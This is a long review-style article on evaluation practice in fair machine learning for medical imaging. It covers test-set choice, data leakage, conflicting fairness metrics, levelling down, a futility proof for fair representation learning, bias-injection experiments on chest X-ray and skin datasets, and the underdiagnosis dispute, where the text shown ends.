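# Evaluation practice in fair machine learning: data leakage, test-set choice and misleading benchmark rankings

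## How fairness methods are tested and ranked

Fair machine learning is the study of how differently a predictive model behaves for different groups of people, and how to reduce the difference. The groups come from a sensitive attribute, which is a recorded characteristic such as sex, age band, race or skin type. A fairness method, also called bias mitigation, is any procedure meant to reduce the difference. Some resample the training data, some change what the model optimises, and some adjust its decisions after training. As in most of machine learning, researchers compare methods by training models, scoring them on test data and ranking the scores.

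Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where large public image collections record patients' age and sex. In an influential early experiment on chest X-rays, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained one set of models only on men and another only on women, with equal numbers of images per disease, over 20 random splits. Each model did worse on the sex missing from its training data. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, models scored significantly lower on that sex than models trained on a balanced set. Findings like this created demand for methods that close the gap, and so for ways to tell which ones work.

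### A chest X-ray classifier, from split to ranking

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of eleven training algorithms, includes an experiment on 370,955 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. The model decides whether an X-ray shows any disease, and patient sex is the sensitive attribute.

One study randomly split its images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, or roughly 297,000, 37,000 and 37,000 images. It kept all images of a patient in the same part, because otherwise a model could be tested on a ribcage that also appeared in its training images. The proportions vary between papers; *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) uses 70/10/20, also separated by patient.

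The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. It adjusts the network to minimise the average error over all training images, ignoring sex. If one sex supplies most of the images, errors on images of that sex dominate the average.

The fairness method EnD (short for "entangle and disentangle"), one of the eleven algorithms, trains the same network on the same images but adds two terms to the training objective, meant to separate information about sex from information about disease. The right weight for each term isn't known in advance, so Zong and colleagues tried 20 settings for every method on every combination of dataset and attribute. They used the validation set to choose among the settings and to decide when to stop training, then evaluated only the chosen model on the test set. They did this with three random seeds and averaged the results.

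They scored models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. They computed AUROC separately for each group and derived two summary numbers from the results. Worst-group performance is the lowest group's AUROC, and the group gap is the highest group's AUROC minus the lowest's. Four rows of their results on MIMIC-CXR follow, in percent. SWAD and SAM are general training techniques that do not use group membership.

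| Method | Sex: worst group | Sex: gap | Race: worst group | Race: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.62 | 1.41 | 85.52 | 0.85 |
| EnD | 85.35 | 1.19 | 84.95 | 0.53 |
| SWAD | 86.23 | 1.39 | 86.38 | 0.88 |
| SAM | 82.69 | 1.75 | 82.54 | 0.12 |

The ranking of methods depends on the metric. For sex, EnD has the smallest gap of the eleven algorithms but ranks only seventh on worst-group score. For race, SAM has by far the smallest gap but also the lowest worst-group score, about three points below plain ERM. Reporting only the gap would make SAM look like the best method for race.

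### What the metrics measure

AUROC is calculated without a decision threshold, but a clinic has to choose a score above which patients get a follow-up. Two error measures matter at that threshold. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of diseased patients the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. The numbers below are invented for a test set of 1,000 men, 200 of them diseased, and 1,000 women, 100 of them diseased.

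| | Model A (ERM) | Model B (fairness method) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, men | 180 of 200 = 90% | 150 of 200 = 75% |
| Sensitivity, women | 80 of 100 = 80% | 75 of 100 = 75% |
| **Sensitivity gap** | **10 points** | **0 points** |
| **Worst-group sensitivity** | **80%** | **75%** |
| False positive rate, men | 80 of 800 = 10% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False positive rate, women | 90 of 900 = 10% | 90 of 900 = 10% |
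| Share flagged, men | 26% | 23% |
| Share flagged, women | 17% | 16.5% |
| AUROC, men / women | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

By the gap, B beats A. By the worst group, A beats B. Both rankings are correct arithmetic on the same predictions.

Two older criteria apply to the same table. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, regardless of their health. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed replacing it with equalised odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, where Y is the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for y = 1, which means equal sensitivity.

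Model B satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails demographic parity because a larger share of the men are ill. A perfect model would also fail, since it would flag 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out the perfect predictor when the true outcome rate differs between groups. Demographic parity also does not guarantee that a model serves both groups well. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a model flags men and women equally often but is right for 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

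Fairness metrics also give conflicting results on real models. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) used empirical risk minimisation (ERM) to train a model to predict "No Finding", so a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. At a fixed threshold, the model made this error more often for Black patients than for White patients. It also recognised healthy Black patients more reliably than healthy White patients, and the two groups' AUROCs did not differ significantly. Depending on which of these standard metrics they chose, a researcher could report a bias against Black patients, a bias in their favour or no bias.

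Papers still do not agree on one measure of fairness. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) defines bias as the gap in area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that weighs missed cases against false alarms. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies and finds no significant difference in the spread of AUROC across subgroups (p = 0.32), but a highly significant difference in worst-case AUROC (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁷).

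### Levelling down

Model B closed its gap by missing 30 more sick men and 5 more sick women than Model A, so neither group gained. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down", which means reaching equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served group down towards the level of the worse-served one.

Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that replacing a model's predictions with coin tosses can narrow the gap in performance between groups. Replacing half of Model A's predictions lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 70% for men and from 80% to 65% for women, which halves the gap. Replacing all of them eliminates the gap but makes the model useless.

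Fairness methods can close a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to the usual instruction to equalise some rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and every group has some of these. For example, a lung cancer screening model might have lower sensitivity for Black patients. Changing doubtful "low risk" predictions to "high risk" for Black patients catches more cancers. Past some point, further changes of that kind lose too much accuracy, and the method can close the remaining gap with a smaller loss by changing doubtful "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". Those white patients lose their follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

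With deep networks there is a further mechanism. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, split each group's test error into label noise N, bias B (systematic failure to fit the data) and variance V (extra error because the model saw only a finite sample). The expected gap between men and women is then

|(N_men + B_men + V_men) − (N_women + B_women + V_women)|.

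A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, and most image datasets store a single label per image, so the noise and bias terms, N and B, are about zero and the gap between groups reduces to the difference in variance, |V_men − V_women|. This difference doesn't appear on the training set, where both groups' errors are near zero, so a fairness term computed there has almost nothing to correct. The term can still degrade the model, which often narrows the gap because the better-served group has more accuracy to lose.

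Using chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that penalise differences between groups. As they increased the penalty, the gaps fell to zero, but AUROC dropped sharply and no group was better off.

Gaps between groups can still matter when the groups compete for a limited resource. Zong and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, where admitting a patient from one group can mean refusing a patient from another. Diagnosis is different, since reading a man's X-ray more accurately doesn't make a woman's diagnosis worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept gaps as a warning sign, but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. Worst-group scores can mislead too, as Zietlow and colleagues note, because a model that flags everybody has a worst-group sensitivity of 100%. A simple remedy, recommended by Ferrante and Echeveste, is to report every group's score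 alongside the gap.

### The main families of methods

Resampling shows the model images from smaller groups more often, so that all groups count equally in training. Adversarial methods add a second network that is trained to predict the patient's sex from the classifier's internal features, and train the classifier to make that prediction fail. Disentanglement methods, such as EnD, aim to store information about the sensitive attribute separately from information about the disease. Adversarial and disentanglement methods make up most of fair representation learning, which removes group information from a model's internal features.

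Worst-group optimisation repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest training loss. The best-known version is GroupDRO. Fairness penalties add a term to the training objective that grows with the difference between the groups' scores, and the researcher chooses how heavily to weight that term.

Group-specific thresholds don't change the trained model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose a separate cut-off for each group so that the chosen rates match with the smallest expected loss. In the invented example, a lower threshold for women might level up their sensitivity from 80% to 90%, matching the men's, but also raise their false positive rate from 10% to 20%. Ten more sick women would get a diagnosis, and 90 more healthy women would get a needless follow-up.

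### Three aims, one leaderboard

The disagreement over metrics stems from a disagreement over purpose. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) identify three aims in the literature, which papers often leave unstated.

Fairness methods can have three aims. The first is equal rates across groups, as in demographic parity or equalised odds, even if performance drops somewhat. The second is the best possible performance for each group on a same-distribution test set, which comes from the same source as the training data, usually by random splitting, and has the same biases. The third is good performance on data without the training bias. Testing for this requires a shifted test set, meaning one that differs from the training data.

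Fair representation learning began as a way to enforce demographic parity, but researchers later compared it with other methods under the other two aims. In the example of the invented patients, a method that flags exactly 15% of each sex achieves perfect parity but performs badly within each group. It flags 150 men, so it misses at least 50 of the 200 who are ill. It also flags 150 women, but only 100 women are ill, so at least 50 of those it flags are healthy. No tuning can remove these errors as long as the method flags 15% of each sex.

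A fairness method can also score worse than ERM on a same-distribution test set but better once the labels are corrected. Suppose a hospital's records miss mild disease in women but not in men. Of 100 sick women, 40 have mild disease and are labelled "healthy". An ERM model that detects signs of sex in the image can learn this pattern and flag only the other 60. A model without access to sex, trained mostly on men, may flag all 100. On a same-distribution test set, the ERM model appears to make no errors for these women, while the other model appears to make 40 false alarms. With corrected labels, ERM's sensitivity for women is 60% and the other model's is 100%.

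Neither model changed between those two tests. Jones and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for fair representation learning on same-distribution data. They also stress that we cannot tell from statistics alone which test is right. For example, a difference between the sexes may be a recording error or a real physiological difference, and telling which requires someone who knows the disease.

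### The datasets that recur

- CheXpert holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients; as *CheXpert* (2019) describes, software read the radiology reports and extracted labels for 14 observations.
- MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and holds, by the count in *DF-DM*, 371,920 chest X-rays of 65,079 patients.
- HAM10000 consists of magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, 9,948 of them with the patient's age and sex.
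- Fitzpatrick17k has 16,012 usable photographs of skin conditions, graded by skin type from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).
- PAPILA is a glaucoma dataset of 420 retinal photographs, two for each of 210 people, with age and sex.

The usable counts for the skin and eye datasets are those of Zong and colleagues.

### Four decisions that can mislead

Between the raw images and the printed ranking, researchers make four decisions that can put the wrong method on top.

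Test distribution is the choice of data used to score a method. A random split gives the test set the same faults as the training set, including wrong labels. Wrong labels can be common. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the labelling software scored only 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR's "No Finding" label, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Some researchers deliberately alter the test set. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples it to represent demographic groups equally while holding disease prevalence steady.

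Data isolation means keeping test patients' data out of every step before the final evaluation. It fails when one patient's images appear on both sides of the split, or when researchers tune on the test set. Zong and colleagues list an earlier benchmark that did the latter by reporting the best test result for each metric.

Model selection determines which trained model represents a method in a comparison. Training EnD with twenty different settings produces twenty models, and the one with the best overall AUROC may not have the best worst-group performance. If a team selects its fairness method by worst-group performance and its ERM baseline by average performance, the fairness method gets an unfair advantage in worst-group comparisons.

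Sample size limits how precisely a test can measure performance for any group. Skin type VI accounts for about 4% of Fitzpatrick17k, or roughly 636 photographs, of which about 61 show a malignant condition. A 10% test split would contain roughly six of these malignant cases, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the group's sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

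## What theory says about test sets drawn like the training data

After a random split, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training set also predicts it in the test set, so a model that stops using it scores lower. Jones and colleagues made this precise for fair representation learning, which removes group information from a network's internal features, starting with a definition of a biased dataset.

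### Three ways a dataset can be biased

A photograph of a skin lesion shows the lesion, which the disease causes, and the surrounding skin, whose pigmentation varies with the patient's race. Jones and colleagues divide every input X in this way into disease features X_D and group features X_G (X_Z and X_A in their notation). D is the patient's true condition, G is the sensitive attribute, and Y is the label in the dataset, which may not match D.

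They call a distribution unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label for someone who already has the disease features:

P(Y | X_D, X_G) = P(Y | X_D)

For the skin lesions, this means that the colour of the surrounding skin does not improve the predictions of a model that already analyses the lesion fully. The definition concerns the data, so a poorly trained model can still do worse for one group on an unbiased dataset.

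Three basic mechanisms break the equality. The disease may look different in different groups, it may be more common in one of them, or the same disease may be labelled differently depending on the group. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives two medical examples of each, one where a model should use the difference and one where it should not.

| Mechanism | What varies between groups | A difference to use | A difference to remove |
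|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | How the disease looks: P(X_D \| D) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease |
| Prevalence disparity | How common the disease is: P(D) | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | Racial groups have unequal access to a skin clinic, which skews the share of malignant lesions the clinic sees |
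| Annotation disparity | How the same disease is labelled: P(Y \| D) | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and reads English better than Spanish |

The two examples in any one row can produce the same statistical pattern. *No Fair Lunch* suggests a rule of thumb for telling them apart, which is to imagine an unbiased hospital using the model and ask whether the difference would still exist there. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, so training a model to ignore age makes it perform worse with no benefit. There is no similar reason to expect a difference caused by an inconsistent referral policy to persist. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, conclude that every method for mitigating bias, and every metric for measuring it, makes some assumption about causes.

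A model can exploit these differences only if the image gives the group away. Jones and Glocker write the ideal prediction as an average over groups:

P(Y | X) = Σ_g P(Y | X, g) · P(g | X)

The model can apply a group's own rule when the image makes that group almost certain, but it applies the same blend of rules to every patient when images reveal nothing about the group. How much images reveal varies widely. Classifiers trained to recognise sex reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR but only 0.642 on the retinal photographs of PAPILA. A chest X-ray model can therefore behave almost as if the patient's sex were one of its inputs.

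### The futility proof

Fair representation learning aims to remove information about the group and keep all other useful information. Jones and colleagues call the first goal effectiveness and the second harmlessness, and define both using mutual information. I(U; V) measures, in bits, how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V, and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Ordinary training (ERM) produces the internal representation R_ERM, and the fairness method produces R_fair.

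Effectiveness means that ERM would have encoded the group and the fairness method does not:

I_train(G; R_ERM) > I_train(G; R_fair) = 0

Harmlessness means that, on the test data, the fair representation is as informative about the label as the whole input:

I_test(Y; R_fair) = I_test(Y; X_D, X_G)

The proof then takes five steps.

1. It assumes that a properly trained ERM network keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest.
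2. A representation that is independent of the group cannot depend on X_G, because X_G reveals the group. So R_fair is a function of X_D alone.
3. By the assumption in step 1, ERM encodes the group only if the group features help to predict the label, which means the training data are biased. Effectiveness requires ERM to encode the group, since otherwise there would be nothing to remove. So effectiveness implies biased training data.
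4. The information in the whole input splits into two parts: I(Y; X_D, X_G) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_G | X_D). A function of X_D can hold no more than the first part. Harmlessness therefore forces the second part to be zero on the test data, which makes the test data unbiased.
5. If training and test data share a distribution, that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased. So no fair representation can be effective and harmless at once.

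Jones and colleagues call this result "futility". A fairness method of this kind has nothing to remove when the data is unbiased, and it loses performance by removing information when the data is biased. Of their 660 training runs, those that used random splits of the unaltered datasets for training and testing fit the prediction. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the result explains why several large benchmarks found no consistent gain over ERM.

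### Two groups and one sign

A small example shows how much can depend on the test set. Groups A and B are equally large, and the disease affects 40% of A and 10% of B. The only evidence of disease is one visible sign, which appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups, so this is a pure prevalence disparity. The counts per 1,000 people are as follows.

| | Sick, with sign | Healthy, with sign | Sick, no sign | Healthy, no sign |
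|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 120 | 80 | 480 |
| Group B | 80 | 180 | 20 | 720 |

In group A, 73% of the people with the sign are sick (320 of 440), so the most accurate rule is to call people with the sign sick and everybody else healthy. It is right for 320 + 480 = 800 people, or 80%. In group B, only 31% of those with the sign are sick (80 of 260), so the most accurate rule is to call everybody healthy, which is right for 90%. A rule that uses group membership can therefore score 80% in A and 90% in B.

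A group-blind rule has to treat both groups alike. Across the two groups, 400 of the 700 people with the sign are sick, so the best blind rule is to follow the sign in both. This rule is 80% accurate in A and also in B, where it correctly classifies 80 sick people with the sign and 720 healthy people without it. On a test set drawn like the training data, the group-aware rule averages 85% accuracy, compared with 80% for the blind rule.

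The ranking reverses when the same two rules are tested on new data in which 40% of both groups are sick. The group-aware rule still calls everybody in B healthy, so its accuracy there falls from 90% to 60%. The blind rule stays at 80% in both groups, which gives it an overall accuracy of 80%, compared with 70% for the group-aware rule. The sign is as reliable as before, and only the prevalence in group B has changed.

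A benchmark that reports only per-group AUROC cannot detect what a model gains or loses by using group information in a pure prevalence disparity. Knowing that a patient belongs to B lowers the estimated risk for everyone in B, but those with the sign still rank above those without it. The risk scores behind both rules have an AUROC of 0.80 in each group, on both tests.

### The price of full independence

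The blind rule ignores group membership, but its output is not independent of the group. It flags everyone with the sign, which is 44% of A and 26% of B, so a flag makes it more likely that the patient belongs to A. Fair representation learning in its standard form goes further and requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups, so the share of patients flagged must match too.

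A blind rule can flag the same share of each group here only by ignoring the sign. Its most accurate option is then to call everyone healthy, which gives 60% accuracy in A and 90% in B. A rule that knows the group can do slightly better on average. To equalize the shares, it flags everyone with the sign in B but only a randomly chosen 59% of those with the sign in A, so that 26% of each group is flagged. Its accuracy is 72% in A and 80% in B.

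Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that some such cost is unavoidable. If a share π of a group is sick and a rule flags a share r, the rule must be wrong for at least |π − r| of the group. When r is the same in both groups, the two error rates therefore satisfy

error_A + error_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

With prevalences of 40% and 10%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The lottery rule's error rates add up to 48 points because the sign itself is unreliable. If the groups' flagged shares differ slightly, the bound falls by that difference.

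Zhao and Gordon checked this on US census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained an adversarial method several times, each time putting more weight on hiding gender. At the highest weight, the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners differed by 2.8 points, compared with 18.9 under ordinary training. The sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5 to 36.0 points, while the gap between them barely changed, from 11.5 to 11.2.

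How much group fairness reduces predictive performance depends on the task. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) reported that the reduction can be small when factors unrelated to the sensitive attribute can predict the target. But Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no representation can guarantee even demographic parity once the distribution of the data shifts. They also showed that no representation can guarantee equalised odds unless its designer takes the specific labelling task into account.

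### Where the futility argument is weak

Zhao and Gordon's bound quantifies the loss, but only for differences in prevalence. The futility proposition also covers presentation and annotation disparities, but it proves only that there is a loss, which could be tiny.

Discarding the group also loses information, but this need not change any decision. In the example, the sign alone carries 0.21 bits of information about the disease, and the sign together with the group carries 0.28. If the prevalence in B were 25% instead of 10%, 57% of the people in B with the sign would be sick, and the best group-aware rule would follow the sign in both groups, as the blind rule does. Discarding the group would still lose information, so it would not be harmless by the definition, but accuracy would be the same.

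The proposition also does not rule out a smaller gap between groups. The group-aware rule has an accuracy gap of 10 points and the blind rule has none. Zhao and Gordon proved that the difference between two groups' error rates cannot exceed the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. If the labels are clean and the same rule is best for both groups, bringing the representations together forces the error rates together. Someone who wants equal error rates can therefore accept the futility proof and still use the method.

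The assumption in step 1 holds only if ERM has enough data to learn which features matter. With little data, an ERM network may pick up group features that have no predictive value. Jones and colleagues accept that removing these features could then help, as other restrictions on a model can, but they doubt that this problem matters for large networks trained on large datasets. The problem is harder to dismiss for a small dataset such as PAPILA, which has only a few hundred photographs.

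Step 2 is the most doubtful. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that a network may have to use group membership to make its representation independent of the group. The lottery rule does this. A presentation disparity can even invalidate the proof. Suppose a disease affects 30% of both groups, and a certain mark appears on all the sick people and no healthy people in group A, but on all the healthy people and no sick people in group B. The feature "mark in A, or no mark in B" identifies every sick person and occurs in 30% of each group. It is therefore independent of the group and loses no information about the disease, yet it depends on group features, which step 2 says is impossible. If ERM had stored the mark and the group separately, this representation would be both effective and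 harmless on same-distribution data.

So the proposition must also assume that the fair representation does not use group features to cancel out differences between groups. Even without this assumption, ERM can learn any rule that a constrained method can, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. A constraint therefore cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on a test set drawn like the training data.

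### Independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness

Petersen and colleagues argue that checking whether a patient's sex or race can be recovered from a network's internal features is a poor test of fairness, though researchers often treat such recovery as a warning sign. A perfect classifier for breast cancer flags far more women than men, so its output reveals something about sex even if it uses sex only to detect the disease. In a simulation where disease prevalences differed between two groups, predicting more diseases made it easier to infer a patient's group from the list of diagnoses.

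Independence does not guarantee fair treatment either. Under the lottery rule, two patients in group A with the same sign can get different results, while a patient in group B with the sign is always flagged. Petersen and colleagues say that another property comes closer to what people worry about, namely that the prediction should stay the same if only the patient's group changes. The blind rule has this property, but the property is hard to define for real images because it isn't clear what should stay fixed. A "male version" of a woman's chest X-ray might need a different torso shape, different organ sizes and perhaps a different presentation of the disease.

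A milder kind of independence, called class-conditional independence, applies separately among the sick and among the healthy. It implies equalised odds. The sign in the example satisfies it exactly, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proved that this property still holds when prevalence changes, whereas full independence does not. For instance, the lottery rule initially flags 26% of each group, but if prevalence in B rises to 40%, it flags 44% of B and still 26% of A.

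Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the difference in prevalence between groups, they removed half of one group's positive cases from both the training and test data. The table gives their results for one tabular dataset and one X-ray task. All gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. Edema is fluid in the lungs, and the sensitive attribute for the X-rays is sex.

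| Dataset and method | AUROC | Gap in share flagged | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (tabular), ERM | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, full independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert edema, ERM | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| CheXpert edema, full independence | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| CheXpert edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

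On the Dutch data, full independence hurt performance, as theory predicts. On the X-rays, trying to enforce independence barely reduced performance and halved the equalised-odds gap. But the removal was incomplete, since a separate classifier could still recover sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains earlier successes of these methods. ERM encodes more about the group than the task requires, and removing the excess can help even where removing everything would hurt.

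Class-conditional independence also has drawbacks. When prevalence differs between groups, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each. A person with the sign has a 73% chance of being sick in group A but a 31% chance in group B, so a model that gives both people the same score misstates the risk for at least one of them. The method can also hide differences among the sick. If patients from one group reach hospital later and sicker, forcing the two groups' sick patients into the same distribution gives a severe case in one group the same representation as a milder case in the other.

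### What equal and unequal group scores can mean

Most fairness audits use disaggregated evaluation: they score the model separately for each group and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. Such scores are hard to interpret. The group-aware rule, for example, is more accurate in B than in A (90% against 80%), but its sensitivity is 80% in A and zero in B, because it never flags anyone in B. More training data would not remove either gap, since the rule is already the most accurate possible for each group.

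In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied ideal predictors, which give the true probability of the outcome given their inputs. Even with unlimited, representative data, such a predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well in every group in any of the situations they analysed. The properties it is guaranteed to have depend on how the groups differ and on whether the model can use group membership.

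| How the groups differ | Ideal predictor without group membership | Ideal predictor with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, but the same link from inputs to outcome | Same score means same risk; error rates can differ | Same score means same risk; error rates can differ |
| Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same | Equal error rates; same score can mean different risks | Same score means same risk; error rates can differ |
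| Same prevalence, but the disease looks different | Neither guaranteed | Same score means same risk; error rates can differ |

Error rates can thus be unequal for an excellent model and equal for a useless one, such as a coin toss.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison. The evaluator chooses a variable that might explain the gap between groups, reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group, and compares the result with that group's own score. For example, the blind rule's flags are correct 73% of the time in A and 31% of the time in B. If the evaluator reweights everyone so that 10% are sick, as in B, flags are correct 31% of the time, so prevalence explains the whole gap.

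The same technique can test whether group membership helps predict the outcome once the inputs are known. Using US census survey data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly all groups, but made only a minor difference to income predictions.

A gap between groups can still be a problem even when differences in their inputs explain it. Suppose the groups have different inputs, but the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in each group, and a model fits badly for inputs that are common in one group. Reweighting by the inputs will attribute the gap to the inputs, whether the cause is unavoidable uncertainty or that the model was trained on too few such patients.

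All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model is for. Pfohl and colleagues show that if only group membership affects who enters the dataset, the ideal group-aware predictor remains correct for the wider population. If group and disease both affect who enters, it may no longer be correct. Suppose the true prevalence in group B is 40%, as in A, but five of every six sick people in B never reach the hospital. Prevalence in B will then be 10% in the hospital's records. On a random test split of those records, the group-aware rule will be 90% accurate for B, but across everyone in B it will be 60% accurate, and no one could detect the difference from the hospital's data alone.

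## Experiments with known bias and altered test sets

Researchers rarely know which biases a real dataset contains, so when they test a fairness method on it, they can seldom tell whether the method removed a bias or only changed the scores. They address this by introducing a bias themselves, or by keeping the model fixed and changing only the test set.

### Injecting bias into real images

Jones and colleagues followed their futility proof with an experiment on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k and PAPILA. They paired each dataset with its recorded sensitive attributes, which gave eleven combinations, such as CheXpert with race. For each combination, they chose a target group: women, non-White patients, patients over 60, or people with skin types IV to VI. They then made three biased copies of the data, changing only the data for sick patients in that group.

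- For a presentation disparity, they reduced the sharpness of half of these patients' images.
- For a prevalence disparity, they deleted half of these patients.
- For an annotation disparity, they relabelled half of these patients as healthy.

Including the unaltered data, there were four versions of each combination. On every version, Jones and colleagues trained ERM, an adversarial method that removes group information, and a class-conditional variant of that method, with five random seeds each. Across the eleven combinations, this made 660 training runs. If the main network in an adversarial method learns to ignore the adversary, the method effectively becomes ERM, and this can go unnoticed. The researchers therefore kept only settings in which the adversary predicted the group about as accurately as always guessing the larger one.

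The same-distribution comparison used random splits of the unaltered data. In all eleven combinations, removing group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same, for both groups. The losses were largest where the images revealed least about the group.

This agrees with the futility proposition but is a weaker test of it than it appears. Jones and colleagues treat the unaltered datasets as unbiased. According to the proposition, unbiased data contain nothing to remove, which does not explain why accuracy fell. They suggest that when the group is hard to detect, the features that reveal it are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing one damages the other. The unaltered datasets may instead have already been biased, as Jones and colleagues say most real datasets are, in which case the proposition predicts the loss. The experiment cannot distinguish between these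 explanations because Jones and colleagues never trained and tested a model on data with the same injected bias.

In the other comparisons, models were trained on a biased copy of the data and tested on unaltered data. Removing group information sometimes helped here, mainly under the presentation disparity, for the group whose images had been blurred, and only where subgroup separability was high. It brought little benefit under the other two disparities. When results from all three disparities were pooled, the method's advantage over ERM rose significantly with separability. At high separability, the group whose data had been altered did better than under ERM and the other group did no worse, but at low separability both groups did substantially worse. The class-conditional variant followed the same pattern.

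The way the blur was added may explain part of this. In training, every blurred image shows a sick patient from the tampered group, so blur perfectly predicts both disease and group membership. An adversary that penalizes group information therefore also penalizes reliance on blur, which is absent from the test set. Few real differences in how a disease presents would identify both the group and the disease so reliably.

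### The underdiagnosis dispute

Research on chest X-rays led to a public argument about whether a test set from the same distribution as the training data can reveal bias at all. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), both separately and combined. The three collections held 707,626 images in total. The researchers split each collection at random by patient and used one decision threshold for everyone. They measured underdiagnosis as the false positive rate for "no finding", which is the share of patients with a disease label whom the model classified as having none.

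On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. On the NIH collection, the rate was instead highest for men and patients over 80, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from that age group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked the opposite error, in which the model flags a patient whose label is "no finding". This error was less common in groups with more underdiagnosis. If the models were simply noisier for some groups, both errors should be more common in those groups, so the researchers concluded that the models are biased towards predicting "healthy" for these patients in particular.

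Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, accepted the measurements but disputed their interpretation. They first point out that the groups differ in age and in the proportion who are healthy. In CheXpert, 7% of images of White women over 40 carry the "no finding" label, compared with 9% for Asian and Black women of the same age. For women under 40, the figures are 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. A model that has learned that young patients are more often healthy will, at a single threshold, classify more of them as healthy, both correctly and incorrectly. This produces the same tendency to predict "healthy" even if doctors missed no diagnoses.

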